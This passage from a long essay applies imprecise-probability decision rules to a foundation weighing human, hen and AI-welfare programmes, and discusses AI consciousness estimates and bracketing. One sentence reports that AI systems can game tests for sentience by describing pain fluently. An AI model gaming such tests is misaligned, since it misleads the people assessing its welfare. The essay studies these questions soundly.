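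$$\frac{50}{\sqrt{h}} = \frac{500w}{\sqrt{1-h}}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \frac{h}{1-h} = \left(\frac{0.1}{w}\right)^2.$$

The best ratio of human to hen spending is (crossover weight / hen weight)². At a hen weight of 0.02 the ratio is 25 to 1, so 96% of the budget goes to the human programme. At 0.5 it is 1 to 25, and the human share is 4%. Every human share in between is best at some hen weight in the range, so both rules permit it.

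Both rules exclude the shares outside those limits. For example, giving the human programme 99% produces 101.5 human units at a hen weight of 0.02 and about 150 at 0.5, while giving it 96% produces more at both weights, about 102 and 196. Under square-root returns, the foundation can no longer put everything into one programme, as it could under constant returns.

| Range of hen weights | Permissible human share, constant returns | Permissible human share, square-root returns |
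|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.5 | Any | 4% to 96% |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | Any | 20% to 80% |
| 0.08 to 0.125 | Any | 39% to 61% |
| 0.12 to 0.5 | None | 4% to 41% |

With constant returns, narrowing the range of weights rules out no splits until the range excludes 0.1, and then only one split remains. With square-root returns, each step of narrowing rules out some splits, whether or not the range still includes 0.1.

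Narrowing the range also reduces how much a mistake can lose. If the foundation accepts the full range, it may give 96% to the human programme. If the hen weight then turns out to be 0.5, that split would produce 196 human units out of a possible 510, or 38%. If the foundation accepts only 0.05 to 0.2, any permissible split achieves at least 80% of what was possible.

An even split does much better than either extreme. It produces at least 83% of the best possible total if a hen's welfare weight is between 0.02 and 0.5, and at least 95% if the weight is between 0.05 and 0.2. These percentages are the same in human and hen units. A foundation willing to split evenly therefore gains less from better evidence about hens than the width of its range suggests.

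These figures depend on how quickly returns diminish. If benefits grew with the fourth root of funding, the full range would permit human shares from about 10 to 90%. If they grew with the three-quarters power of funding, which is much closer to constant returns, it would permit shares from about 0.2 to 99.8%. The foundation may have better evidence on diminishing returns than on how much hens feel, since it can ask each organisation what it would do with half the money.

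### Mogensen's two charities

So far, the foundation has treated the yields as settled. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) drops that assumption and argues that maximality then permits choices that many people would think obviously wrong. He compares giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation with giving to the Against Malaria Foundation. Make-A-Wish grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 per wish. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for bed nets at about $4.50 each, and GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the charity saved a young child's life for roughly every $4,500 spent.

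Peter Singer argues that donors should prefer the nets because saving a life is better than making a wish come true. Mogensen replies that this holds only if all else is equal, and that all else includes every effect of the gift, however far in the future. Saving children could increase the population, or it could reduce it, since parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer. The studies he cites disagree about which effect is larger. A bigger population might damage the environment, but it might also produce more inventions. Each of these effects could slightly change the chance that humanity dies out.

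Slight changes are enough, because so many people could live in the future. Mogensen cites a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which he describes as conservative, that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. A gift of $1 million to the Against Malaria Foundation would save about 220 children. On Bostrom's figure, raising extinction risk by about two trillionths of a percentage point would cancel out that benefit.

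Nobody has evidence precise enough to rule out a change of that size in either direction. Mogensen concludes that a reasonable person should hold a set of probability functions instead of a single one, and that the set will probably contain at least one function on which Make-A-Wish does more expected good. Maximality then permits even a donor who cares only about doing the most good to give to either charity. So does E-admissibility when these are the only two options.

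He cannot prove that the set must be that wide, because there is no accepted theory of how imprecise a person's probabilities should be on given evidence. He appeals to intuition instead and leaves the burden of proof with those who disagree. His conclusion is also more modest than the example suggests, since he is inclined to believe that the usual priorities of effective altruists are correct and doesn't insist on maximality. He says he lacks a decision theory that takes the long term seriously and supports those priorities without understating how little anyone knows.

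Adding options could restore some guidance under E-admissibility. Suppose a probability function favours Make-A-Wish because it predicts that bed nets will lead to harmful population growth. On that function, paying for family planning would presumably do more good than either charity. If every function that favours Make-A-Wish over the nets favours some third option even more, Make-A-Wish is never best, and E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality might still permit it, because the better option could differ between functions. Mogensen doubts that suitable alternatives exist, since each would need good evidence that it works and has no bad side effects.

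### Unknown effects and imprecise weights together

Mogensen's donor is choosing between two charities that both help children, so knowing exactly how a hen's welfare compares with a person's would not help. The foundation could know every consequence of its programmes and still be unable to rank them, because its welfare weights are imprecise.

Imprecise weights can also be overcome by a large enough yield of hen units, whereas his argument applies however large the benefit is. Even if the Against Malaria Foundation saved ten times as many children, a change in extinction risk of about 20 trillionths of a percentage point would be enough to cancel the benefit, and nobody could rule that out either.

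A real programme can have both problems, and together they can prevent a verdict even when neither would do so alone. Suppose the foundation has narrowed the hen weight to between 0.2 and 0.5, but now thinks side effects could leave the hen programme's yield anywhere between 400 and 1,600 hen units.

| What the foundation knows | Total for the hen programme | Is the human programme (100) permissible? |
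|---|---|---|
| Yield is 1,000, weight is 0.2 to 0.5 | 200 to 500 | No |
| Yield is 400 to 1,600, weight is 0.3 | 120 to 480 | No |
| Yield is 400 to 1,600, weight is 0.2 to 0.5 | 80 to 800 | Yes |

The yield varies by a factor of 4 and the weight by a factor of 2.5, so if any yield can be paired with any weight, their product varies by a factor of 10.

The problem is worse when the foundation doesn't know whether side effects would make the hen programme harmful on balance. If the yield could be anywhere from −500 to 2,500 hen units, the human programme remains permissible at every positive hen weight, so research on how much hens feel could not rule it out.

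This question is unresolved for campaigns to help chickens. *Chicken welfare reforms may be beneficial or harmful* examines how such reforms affect wild arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. A reform can change how much feed chickens eat, and growing feed affects how many arthropods live on the land. On the post's estimates, these effects would be small enough to ignore if a cage-free reform changed the amount of feed by less than about 0.1%, or if a given increase in welfare mattered less than 3% as much in an arthropod as in a chicken. According to the post, neither condition is safe to assume, and it is unclear whether the reforms do good or harm overall. Evaluating such a reform requires a weight for hens, a weight for arthropods and a forecast of whether the arthropods gain or lose.

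The human programme can have the same problem. If it might raise or lower the number of chickens people eat, with an effect of up to 300 hen units either way, that effect is worth at most 6 human units at a hen weight of 0.02 but up to 150 at 0.5. Someone who gives hens a high weight therefore faces more uncertainty about every programme, including those meant for people. Under a proposal called bracketing, the foundation would set aside the groups for which it can't tell whether an option does good or harm.

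### The complaint that these rules permit too much

Many people will take Mogensen's example as a reason to reject maximality. A rule that permits funding either bed nets or a day as a superhero doesn't help a donor choose between them. One could go further and argue that we are more certain that the nets are better than we are of any principle of decision theory, so a rule that doesn't imply this must be wrong.

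Defenders of maximality reply that a rule shouldn't supply opinions the decision-maker doesn't have. Mogensen quotes Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, who say that maximality "does not contrive a preference between incommensurable options where there is none". He adds that any other rule that ranks options in pairs by their expected values must sometimes require a strict preference that part of the person's set of probabilities doesn't support.

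The running case supports the reply, since Gamma-maximin and minimax regret gave the foundation extra guidance only because of the unit it chose. A rule that permits both programmes seems better than one that hides this dependence on the unit.

However, the reply defends only the rule, not the range of weights, and a decision-maker who includes every weight anyone has proposed will get very little guidance from any careful rule. The participants in *Discussions of P(sentience) of small animals miss the point* disagree about how wide the range should be. One argues that nobody has a good theory of how neurons give rise to welfare, so it would be unreasonable to be confident that simpler brains have much smaller welfare ranges. On this view, a shrimp's small brain is evidence that it may not be sentient at all, but only weak evidence that a sentient shrimp has faint feelings. That leaves a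 reasonable probability that its welfare range is similar to a human's, which is enough to guide action. The post's author starts instead from an imprecise opinion that offers no guidance by itself, and sees too little evidence to move far from it.

Another participant gives a reason to distrust probabilities that people assign to rival models without much evidence. The participant imagines asking seven-year-olds whether gravity weakens with the 2nd, 20th or 200th power of distance. If 60% choose the 2nd, which is correct, and the rest divide equally between the other two, the average answer is about the 45th power, which is precise but far from the truth. The participant thinks that some models deserve far less weight than they usually get, but doesn't conclude that people should use ranges.

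The example shows how averaging guesses can go wrong, and it is a fair warning to anyone who wants to replace the hen range with one number. But it doesn't show that every range is equally good. The foundation should be able to give a reason for keeping 0.02 and 0.5 in its set, just as it would for choosing 0.1. If it picked the endpoints mainly to be safe, the lack of guidance results partly from that choice.

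### How much weak comparisons can exclude

Imprecise weights can still rule out many options. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, studies the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Someone who refuses all comparisons between individuals must treat every outcome on the frontier as equally acceptable. Pivato finds that even very weak comparisons can narrow the choice to a relatively small part of the frontier.

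Pivato's model requires comparisons between individuals to respect each individual's own ranking of the states it could be in. It also requires that, for any state of one individual, every other individual has a possible state that is at least as good and one that is at least as bad. This second condition is easy to accept among people, because whatever one person is going through, somebody else could be clearly better or worse off, but it may fail between species. If a hen's worst state is only a tenth as bad as a person's, no hen can be as badly off as a person in the worst agony. The foundation's calculations don't need this condition, since they compare gains in welfare, not levels of welfare. But because the condition may fail, Pivato's finding about people doesn't automatically carry over to people and hens.

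The same thing can happen with welfare weights, as in an invented list of six proposals that cost the same. All six are on the frontier because each one that does more for hens does less for people.

| Proposal | Human units | Hen units | Total at hen weight 0.02 | Total at 0.5 | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | No |
| B | 90 | 2,000 | 130 | 1,090 | No |
| C | 70 | 4,000 | 150 | 2,070 | Yes |
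| D | 40 | 4,600 | 132 | 2,340 | Yes |
| E | 10 | 4,640 | 103 | 2,330 | No |
| F | 0 | 4,650 | 93 | 2,325 | No |

Proposal C beats A and B at every hen weight in the range, and D beats E and F. Moving from A to B gains 200 hen units for each human unit given up, and moving from B to C gains 100. Both rates are above 50, so both moves are improvements at every permitted weight. Moving from D to E or from E to F gains fewer than 2 hen units for each human unit given up, so both moves are losses at every permitted weight. Only the move from C to D, at a rate of 20, could be an improvement or a loss depending on which weight is right. The foundation would exclude four of the six proposals even though the highest permitted hen weight is 25 times the lowest.

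This is possible because the rate of exchange changes so much along the list. Diminishing returns have a similar effect, which is why square-root returns excluded the most lopsided budgets. With constant returns, the rate between the original human and hen programmes stays at 10 however the foundation divides its money, so the range excludes none of the splits.

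## Including AI systems that may have no moral weight

The foundation puts the hen weight at no less than 0.02, so a large enough benefit to hens would settle its choice. A minimum above zero is hard to defend for AI systems, because they might have no welfare at all. Suppose the foundation receives a proposal to improve how companies treat AI systems, for example by letting a chatbot leave conversations that distress it.

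### Doubts about status, numbers and benefits

It is harder to tell whether an AI system has feelings than whether a hen does. *Dangers on both sides*, a talk about AI sentience, points out that AI systems can differ from us much more than animals do, and that they can game tests for sentience. A language model has learned from human writing, so it can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any.

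Researchers also disagree about how to count AI individuals. Birnbaum (2026), in *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds*, notes that the number of digital minds depends on what the moral patient is, which might be each piece of hardware or some psychologically continuous entity associated with a model. Schwitzgebel, in *Strange Intelligence*, imagines future AI persons that divide and merge at will. Suppose a measure gives each individual 0.2 units of welfare, and 10,000 copies of one model are running. Total AI welfare is then 2,000 units if each copy is an individual, but 0.2 units if the model as a whole is one individual.

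It is also unclear what would help AI systems. Birnbaum thinks we understand too little about what welfare states models might have to know which interventions improve them. Some AI researchers and philosophers think most of a system's pleasant and unpleasant experiences might occur during training. If so, letting it leave conversations after its release would do little. If each conversation is a separate individual, ending one early might cut short a life worth living.

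The last two doubts concern the gains $g_i$, not the welfare weight.

### Probability and weight

The probability that an AI system is a moral patient is distinct from the welfare weight it would have if it were one. A commenter on *Digital consciousness model results and key takeaways* observes that AIs could be conscious and still have negligible welfare, because their experiences might be neither pleasant nor unpleasant, or their feelings might be extremely faint.

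Someone who maximises expected value can multiply the probability that an AI system has moral status by the weight its welfare would have if it does. If the probability is between 0.01 and 0.3 and the weight is between 0.1 and 10, the combined weight is between 0.001 and 3. A measure that yields 2,000 AI units would then be worth between 2 and 6,000 human units.

This calculation allows any probability to go with any weight, which may be too generous. A lenient theory of consciousness makes it likely that AI systems qualify, but may do so by including systems with very faint feelings, while a strict theory may include few systems but imply that those few matter a lot. If the foundation took only two theories seriously, one pairing a probability of 0.3 with a weight of 0.1 and the other pairing 0.01 with 10, the combined weights would be 0.03 and 0.1. The foundation can avoid mixing numbers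 from different theories by recording the probability and the weight separately, as some funding models do, and multiplying them only within each theory.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, estimated the probability that various systems are conscious. They used 13 views about what consciousness requires, from theories in neuroscience to the informal idea that systems are conscious if they seem like people. Using a list of 206 indicators, they asked experts how likely chickens and the large language models of 2024 were to have features such as an internal model of themselves. They supplied their own answers for humans and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The model starts from a probability of one in six, updates it separately under each view, and averages the results.

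| System | Median probability of consciousness, all views weighted equally |
|---|---|
| Humans | 85% |
| Chickens | 47% |
| Large language models from 2024 | 8% |
| ELIZA | 0.6% |

The figure for language models covers a lot of disagreement. The median was 57% on the view that emphasises cognitive complexity but 2% on the view based on similarity to biological organisms. The expert data are also limited, since only six people answered every question about language models and only two did for chickens. The language models assessed were from 2024, so they do not include later reasoning models.

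Shiller and colleagues warn against concluding that language models have an 8% chance of being conscious, because they chose the starting probability of one in six mainly for illustration. Their likelihood ratio is 0.43, meaning that the evidence is 0.43 times as probable if the 2024 models are conscious as if they are not. Multiplying the starting odds by 0.43 gives the 8%. If we assume, as a rough approximation, that the ratio would be the same for other starting points, a starting probability of 2% becomes about 1%, and one of 50% becomes about 30%. Uncertainty about the starting probability alone would therefore produce a range from 1% to 30%, even among people who agree about the evidence.

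Some philosophers would go further and decline to estimate the probability that an AI system is conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) cites McClelland (2025), who defends agnosticism about artificial consciousness, arguing that current methods cannot support a verdict either way. Such an agnostic might accept almost any probability between 0 and 1.

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad (2025, *Futures with Digital Minds*) asked 67 people with relevant expertise when digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, would first exist. The median probabilities were 4.5% by 2025, 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. These are probabilities that at least one such system exists, so the probability for any particular system could be much lower. Respondents counted only minds with roughly human welfare capacity or more, so the estimates already include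 a judgement about weight and leave out any minds that matter less than a human. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds likely or important.

Neither project estimates a welfare weight. There seems to be no published range for AI systems comparable to Rethink Priorities' ranges for farmed animals, and Birnbaum lists the welfare capacity of digital minds relative to humans and animals as an open question. The closest estimate comes from a survey that asked what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, will belong to systems with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The most common answer was zero and the median was 7.5%, but a minority gave high figures, which raised the mean to 23%.

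Respondents who took such systems seriously argued that digital minds could run on faster hardware, have more experiences per hour, and need not have biological limits on feeling. Sceptics replied that more processing might only help a system distinguish between similar states, which is the acuity problem again. Others doubted that "1,000 times a human's capacity" means anything. With so little agreement, an upper limit of 10 on the weight is as arbitrary as one of 1 or 1,000.

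### The AI measure

The foundation's new proposal, the AI measure, yields 2,000 AI units if the systems it covers have welfare. The foundation accepts probabilities from 0 to 0.2 that they do, and a weight of up to 1 if they do, so the combined AI weight ranges from 0 to 0.2. For simplicity, the foundation treats the number of individuals and the benefit to each as settled. It also lets the AI weight vary independently of the hen weight, so the weight set is now a rectangle.

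| Hen weight | AI weight | Human programme | Hen programme | Joint programme | AI measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 100 | 20 | 54 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 54 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 500 | 270 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 100 | 500 | 270 | 400 |

Maximality permits all four options. The AI measure is worse than each of the others if AI systems have no weight, and better than each if the AI weight is 0.2 and the hen weight is 0.02. E-admissibility permits the human programme, the hen programme and the AI measure, because each is best at one or more corners, but it still excludes the joint programme.

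Gamma-maximin gives the AI measure a score of zero, so it ranks below any option that does some good in its worst case. The rule still picks the human programme in human units. Gamma-maximax still picks the hen programme, by 500 to 400.

Only minimax regret, which looks for the smallest possible shortfall from the best available option, changes its choice.

| Option | Largest regret without the AI measure | Largest regret with it |
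|---|---|---|
| Human programme | 400 | 400 |
| Hen programme | 80 | 380 |
| Joint programme | 230 | 346 |
| AI measure | n/a | 500 |

With welfare measured in human units, the rule previously picked the hen programme. It now picks the joint programme, although the foundation has learned nothing new about people or hens and will not fund the AI measure.

### How an unchosen option changes the choice

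Without the AI measure, the hen programme falls at most 80 units short at a hen weight of 0.02, because the best alternative is the human programme, worth 100. With the AI measure included, the best alternative may be worth 400, so the shortfall can be 380. The joint programme is worth 34 units more than the hen programme at that hen weight, so its largest regret is 34 units smaller.

Those 34 units were also at stake before the AI measure was added, but they didn't affect the choice. The joint programme did worse under the rule because it is worth 230 units less than the hen programme if the hen weight is 0.5. The AI measure creates larger regrets elsewhere, so that gap no longer affects the choice, and the rule accepts a possible loss of 230 units to avoid a possible loss of 34.

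Missing an opportunity to help AI systems is a real loss if they matter, as a defender of minimax regret could reply. But funding the hen programme and funding the joint programme both miss that opportunity completely, so it seems to give no reason to prefer one to the other. The rule is also easy to manipulate because its choice depends on which options are on the menu. Staff who wanted the joint programme could get it by adding a speculative AI proposal that they expected the board to reject.

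The result is also very sensitive to the highest AI weight, the number the foundation knows least about. Under minimax regret, the foundation funds the hen programme if that weight is below 0.125, the joint programme between 0.125 and 0.227, the human programme between 0.227 and 0.3, and the AI measure above 0.3. If it raised the weight from 0.2 to 0.25 because it decided that AI systems might matter more than it had thought, it would switch from the joint programme to the human programme.

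Dividing the budget rules out the joint programme, but the recommended split still depends on which options are available. If benefits are proportional to funding, minimax regret without the AI measure would give one-sixth of the money to the human programme and the rest to the hens. With the AI measure available, it would give about 57% to the hens, 43% to the AI measure and nothing to the human programme.

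An advantage of maximality and E-admissibility is that adding an option can rule out existing ones but can't make an excluded option permissible.

The unit problem also remains. In hen units, minimax regret favours the human programme until the AI measure is added, and then favours the AI measure. AI units can't be used as the common unit, because the AI weight may be zero, in which case no number of AI units would equal one human unit.

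The switch to the joint programme depends on the corner where hens matter little and AI systems matter a lot. If the foundation judged that an AI unit never counts for more than a hen unit, that corner would disappear. Minimax regret would again select the hen programme, whose largest regret would be 200, compared with 265 for the joint programme. But Shiller and colleagues' results give some reason to keep the corner. Language models scored higher than chickens on two of the 13 views, those about cognitive complexity and seeming like a person. The scores are probabilities of consciousness, not welfare weights, but someone who takes either view seriously would find it hard to rule out that an AI unit counts for more than a hen unit.

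### What a lower bound of zero does

If the AI weight may be zero, the AI measure can't rule out any option that would still do some good at zero weight. This holds however large the measure's yield, even if it rose from 2,000 AI units to 2 billion. With a lower bound of 0.001, the measure would beat the human programme at every permitted set of weights if it yielded more than 100,000 AI units, and all three of the other programmes if it yielded more than 500,000.

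A high enough upper bound stops the other programmes from ruling out the AI measure. If the measure yields $A$ AI units and the highest AI weight is $u$, both maximality and E-admissibility permit it when

$$uA \ge 100.$$

The best of the other three programmes is always worth at least 100 human units, and exactly 100 when the hen weight is 0.1 or less. The measure as proposed can therefore be kept only if the highest AI weight is at least 0.05. A foundation that set no upper limit on the AI weight would have to keep every proposal that might benefit AI systems, however small the benefit.

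Including zero even interferes with comparisons between two AI measures. Suppose a second measure costs the same as the first but yields only 1,000 AI units. It is worth half as much at every positive weight, but the two tie at zero, so the first measure isn't better at every weight. Maximality, as defined here, permits both. E-admissibility excludes the second measure, because it ties with the first only at zero, where the human programme is worth more than either. Bradley's remedy for options that are permitted only because of a tie would also exclude it.

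An AI measure can avoid the problem of a zero weight if it also benefits people. Some experts in Caviola and Saad's survey suggested that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, could serve both AI safety and AI welfare. A measure that yielded 101 human units as well as its 2,000 AI units would beat the human programme at every point in the weight set.

The foundation should also ask whether zero belongs in the set. Thinking that consciousness might require biology isn't enough to justify including it. Someone who gives that theory a probability of at most 90%, and thinks AI systems have at least a 5% chance of moral status if it is false, must give them an overall probability of at least 0.5%. Including zero means accepting complete certainty that AI systems have no moral status as a reasonable opinion, which is hard to defend when experts disagree so much.

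However, the lower bound could still be zero for other reasons. The systems might be conscious but incapable of feeling good or bad, or the measure might not help them. Even if the foundation is sure that the lower bound is positive, it may have no reason to choose 0.001 over 0.000001. The yield needed for the measure to be the better option at every point in the range would then be finite but unknown.

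### Proportionate concern, precaution and the cost of mistakes

In *The ant you can save*, Jeff Sebo and Andreas Mogensen propose a middle way between ignoring beings whose sentience is uncertain and treating them all as sentient. They recommend estimating how likely a being is to be sentient and how likely it is to matter morally, and protecting it in proportion. For the foundation, this means multiplying the weight by the probability. With a precise probability of 8% and a weight of 1, the AI measure would be worth 160 human units, enough to rule out the human programme. With a range of probabilities, the method gives a range of weights, so the foundation still needs a rule for choosing.

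The philosopher Jonathan Birch's approach requires less numerical precision. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) review his book *The Edge of Sentience* and Sebo's *The Moral Circle* in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*. Birch calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to identify welfare risks and assess precautions. He includes AI systems that have the computational markers of sentience proposed by certain theories. He thinks anyone whose decisions might make a candidate suffer should consider which precautions would be proportionate, and he would leave that judgement to informed panels of citizens.

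Candidacy makes it unreasonable to set the upper bound at zero, but it doesn't determine either bound. A panel could recommend cheap precautions, such as keeping a copy of a retired model, without deciding how many AI units equal a human one. It would find the foundation's problem harder, where helping AI systems means giving up 100 units of human welfare or benefits to hens worth up to 500 units. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong complain that Birch says too little about what makes a precaution proportionate, and they expect panels to favour humans.

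They also distinguish precaution from expected-value reasoning. Expected-value reasoning supports giving up 1 unit to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000, since the expected loss is 10. Giving up 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500 is precautionary in a stricter sense, because the expected loss is only 5. They find it unclear whether Birch wants precaution in this stricter sense, and they say Sebo's book is neutral between the two approaches.

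Strict precaution resembles Gamma-maximin, but the foundation must still decide which mistake to guard against. Suppose people, hens and AI systems each suffer a loss that the programme for them would remove. To avoid spending money on beings that hardly matter, the foundation could compare the least good each programme could do. Gamma-maximin would then favour the human programme. To avoid neglecting beings that matter a great deal, it could instead compare the greatest loss each programme could leave. The rule would then favour the hen programme, which would leave at most 500 units of loss (100 for people and 400 for AI systems), compared with 600 for the AI programme and 900 for the human programme.

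Other writers worry more about attributing welfare to systems that have none. *Dangers on both sides* contrasts AI systems with chickens, which people could treat well without giving up much, even if chickens don't matter. The table of totals shows the loss from a mistake in either direction. If AI systems have no weight, funding the AI measure could forgo 500 units of benefit to hens. If their weight is 0.2, funding the human programme instead forgoes 300 units.

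Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that granting AI systems personhood would be unjustified and disastrous. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of their architecture, and that any consciousness they did have would be the wrong kind for personhood. They also fear that giving AI systems almost any rights would put society on a slippery slope towards disempowering humans. Their argument about architecture is a reason to lower the probability that these systems have moral status, though not to zero, and to lower the upper bound on their welfare weight accordingly.

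Hoel and Aguirre's warning about rights concerns what AI measures would do to people, so that harm should be counted when estimating the measures' gains. If the foundation expected its AI measure to harm people by $k$ human units, the measure would be worth between $-k$ and $400-k$. Maximality and E-admissibility would still permit it for any $k$ up to 300, but it could now do net harm, so Gamma-maximin would rank it below doing nothing. Their argument applies most directly to measures that give AI systems legal powers. Letting a chatbot leave a conversation gives it much less power than letting it own property, so the expected harm to people should be smaller too.

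## Choosing among the options that remain permissible

Adding AI systems gave the foundation another option it may fund but did not help it choose. Maximality and E-admissibility both still permit the human programme and the hen programme, and the foundation can pay for only one of them in full. Statisticians and philosophers have proposed several ways to choose among permissible options.

### A security test for the survivors

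Levi treats E-admissibility as only the first stage of a decision. Schervish and colleagues describe his theory as lexicographic, meaning that it applies considerations in a fixed order and uses each one only to choose among the options left by the earlier ones. The next consideration after E-admissibility could be, for example, a security index, which compares how badly each option could turn out.

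Discarding options that are never best before applying the security test can change the choice. In their example of two opposite bets and a safe payment of 0.4, Gamma-maximin picks the safe payment. Levi's procedure first discards the safe payment because it is never best, then applies the security test to the bets. Both bets have the same minimum value, 0.25, so both remain permissible. Jansen and colleagues use a similar example in which the probability of the event lies between 0.3 and 0.8. The bet on the event is then worth at least 0.3 and the bet against it at least 0.2, so the security test would choose the bet on the event.

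For the foundation, the first stage removes the joint programme. The security test then picks the human programme in human units, by 100 to 20, and the hen programme in hen units, by 1,000 to 200, the same reversal that affected Gamma-maximin. Levi's procedure still improves on Gamma-maximin alone, because no choice of unit can make it select an option that is never best. When the unit is a bundle of 1 human unit and 10 hen units, for example, Gamma-maximin selects the joint programme, whereas Levi's procedure leaves the human and hen programmes tied at about 17 bundles each.

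A narrower security test that checked only whether an option could do net harm would give the same result whichever unit was used. But it couldn't distinguish between two programmes that both do net good at every weight.

### How much of the range favours each option

Another idea is to prefer the option that is best over more of the weight set. Jansen and colleagues propose two measures of this "extent of E-admissibility". The maximal extent is the distance between the two most different probability functions at which an option is best. The uniform extent is half the width of the largest cube that fits inside the set of functions at which the option is best. If each function is the opinion of one committee member, these measures show how much the members can disagree about the probabilities while still agreeing on the option.

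In an example from Jansen and colleagues, the bet on an event is best when the event's probability is between 0.5 and 0.8, and the bet against it is best between 0.3 and 0.5. The bet on the event has a maximal extent of 0.3 and a uniform extent of 0.15, compared with 0.2 and 0.1 for the bet against it. They suggest that one could prefer the bet on the event because its extents are larger.

With a single unknown number, the uniform extent is always half the maximal extent, so there is no need to calculate both. With more unknowns, the ratio can vary. If the AI measure is still on the list, with a hen weight between 0.02 and 0.5 and an AI weight between 0 and 0.2, the possible pairs of weights form a rectangle, and each option is best over some area of it. The foundation could take an option's maximal extent to be the largest difference in either weight between two points in its area, and its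 uniform extent to be half the side of the largest square that fits inside that area.

| Option | Maximal extent | Uniform extent | Share of the rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human programme | 0.08 | 0.025 | 4% |
| Hen programme | 0.40 | 0.083 | 60% |
| AI measure | 0.38 | 0.063 | 36% |

The hen programme and the AI measure have almost the same maximal extent. But the area where the AI measure is best narrows to a point, because at a hen weight of 0.4 it is best only if the AI weight is at its upper limit. The uniform extent reflects this narrowing, unlike the maximal extent.

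All these figures depend on how the foundation measures the weights. With only the human and hen programmes, the shares are:

| Scale | Human programme is best over | Hen programme is best over |
|---|---|---|
| Even steps in the hen weight (0.02 to 0.5) | 17% | 83% |
| Logarithmic | 50% | 50% |
| Even steps in the human weight (2 to 50) | 83% | 17% |

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios. The crossover weight of 0.1 is five times the bottom of the range and a fifth of the top, so it falls exactly in the middle. This scale is arguably the fair one, because switching from human units to hen units reverses it without stretching any part of it. However, it makes the result very sensitive to the lower bound. If the foundation lowered that bound from 0.02 to 0.002, the human programme's share would rise from 50% to 71%, whereas on an even scale of hen weights it would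 rise from 17% to 20%. A logarithmic scale also cannot include zero, so it cannot be used for AI systems that may have no weight.

### Degrees of justification

Some critics of maximality go further and treat justification itself as a matter of degree. They complain that under maximality a single dissenting probability function can block a comparison that every other function supports by a wide margin. A proposal from 2026 keeps maximality's verdict when one option is better at every point. When neither is, it takes the midpoint $m$ and the half-width $r$ of each option's range of expected values, and the degree to which $a$ is favoured over $b$ is

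$$\frac{m(a)-m(b)}{r(a)+r(b)}.$$

In human units, the hen programme's total has a midpoint of 260 and a half-width of 240, while the human programme is worth exactly 100. The formula favours the hen programme to degree (260 − 100)/240, or about 0.67, which is the difference between the 83% and 17% shares. In hen units, it favours the human programme to the same degree.

The formula does better on the kind of case its supporters have in mind. When the lowest hen weight is 0.099, maximality still permits the human programme because that programme leads by 1 unit at the bottom of the range. The formula favours the hen programme to a degree of more than 0.99 in human units and about 0.98 in hen units. Someone who finds maximality absurd here can therefore say so without having to choose between the two units.

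Opponents of such a formula reply that neither the number of probability functions in the set that favour an option nor the size of the region they fill is evidence for that option. A function belongs to the set because the evidence did not rule it out, which does not show that it is more or less likely than the others. If one function were better supported than another, they argue, the decision-maker should have dropped the weaker one.

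The critics answer that the boundary of the set is usually vague, and that it would be strange if people could tell plausible functions from implausible ones but make no finer distinctions. That seems right, and it supports recording those distinctions, but it doesn't justify the formula, which uses only the ends of each range and not how plausible the weights are. For example, the foundation could keep 0.02 to 0.5 as its full range and mark 0.12 to 0.4 as the part it finds most credible. The hen programme is better throughout the inner range, whichever unit is used. The foundation could then fund it and state openly that the choice depends on giving less credence to the outer weights. It would need a reason for choosing that inner range, especially for putting the lower end just above the crossover weight.

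### Bracketing

A donor may be sure how an option affects some beings but have no idea whether it helps or harms others. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops two ways of setting aside the effects the donor can't assess. It applies them to the choice between malaria nets and Make-A-Wish. Mogensen had used this choice to show that maximality, a rule that seems reasonable, is in tension with the usual priorities of effective altruists.

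| Beneficiary | Nets, resources run out | Nets, resources last | Wish, resources run out | Wish, resources last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Child who wants a wish | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Future generations | −100 | 50 | −100 | 50 |

The chance that resources run out is 0.3 if the donor pays for the wish, and anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 if the donor pays for nets, since saving lives may increase the population. The wish has an expected total of 6, and the nets have an expected total between −60 and 15. Neither option is better at every probability, so maximality permits both.

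Bottom-up bracketing compares the options for each beneficiary separately. It drops any beneficiary for whom neither option is better at every probability, unless the two are always equal, and then adds up the results for the rest. Kollin and colleagues drop future generations, which leaves 10 for the nets against 1 for the wish.

The paper's figures need a small correction for this argument to work. The expected value for future generations is 5 from the wish and between −70 and 5 from the nets, so the nets are never better for them and are usually worse. By the paper's definition, that comparison is clear, and future generations should not be bracketed out. Neither form of bracketing then recommends the nets. If the chance of depletion with the nets could be as low as 0.2, the expected value of the nets for future generations could be as high as 20. It would then be unclear which option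 is better for them, and the argument would work as intended.

Top-down bracketing looks at groups instead of individuals. It finds every group for which the combined comparison has a clear answer, but would not if anyone else were added. It ranks one option above another only if that option is at least as good for all these groups and better for at least one. With the corrected figures, the two children form the only such group, so top-down bracketing also recommends the nets.

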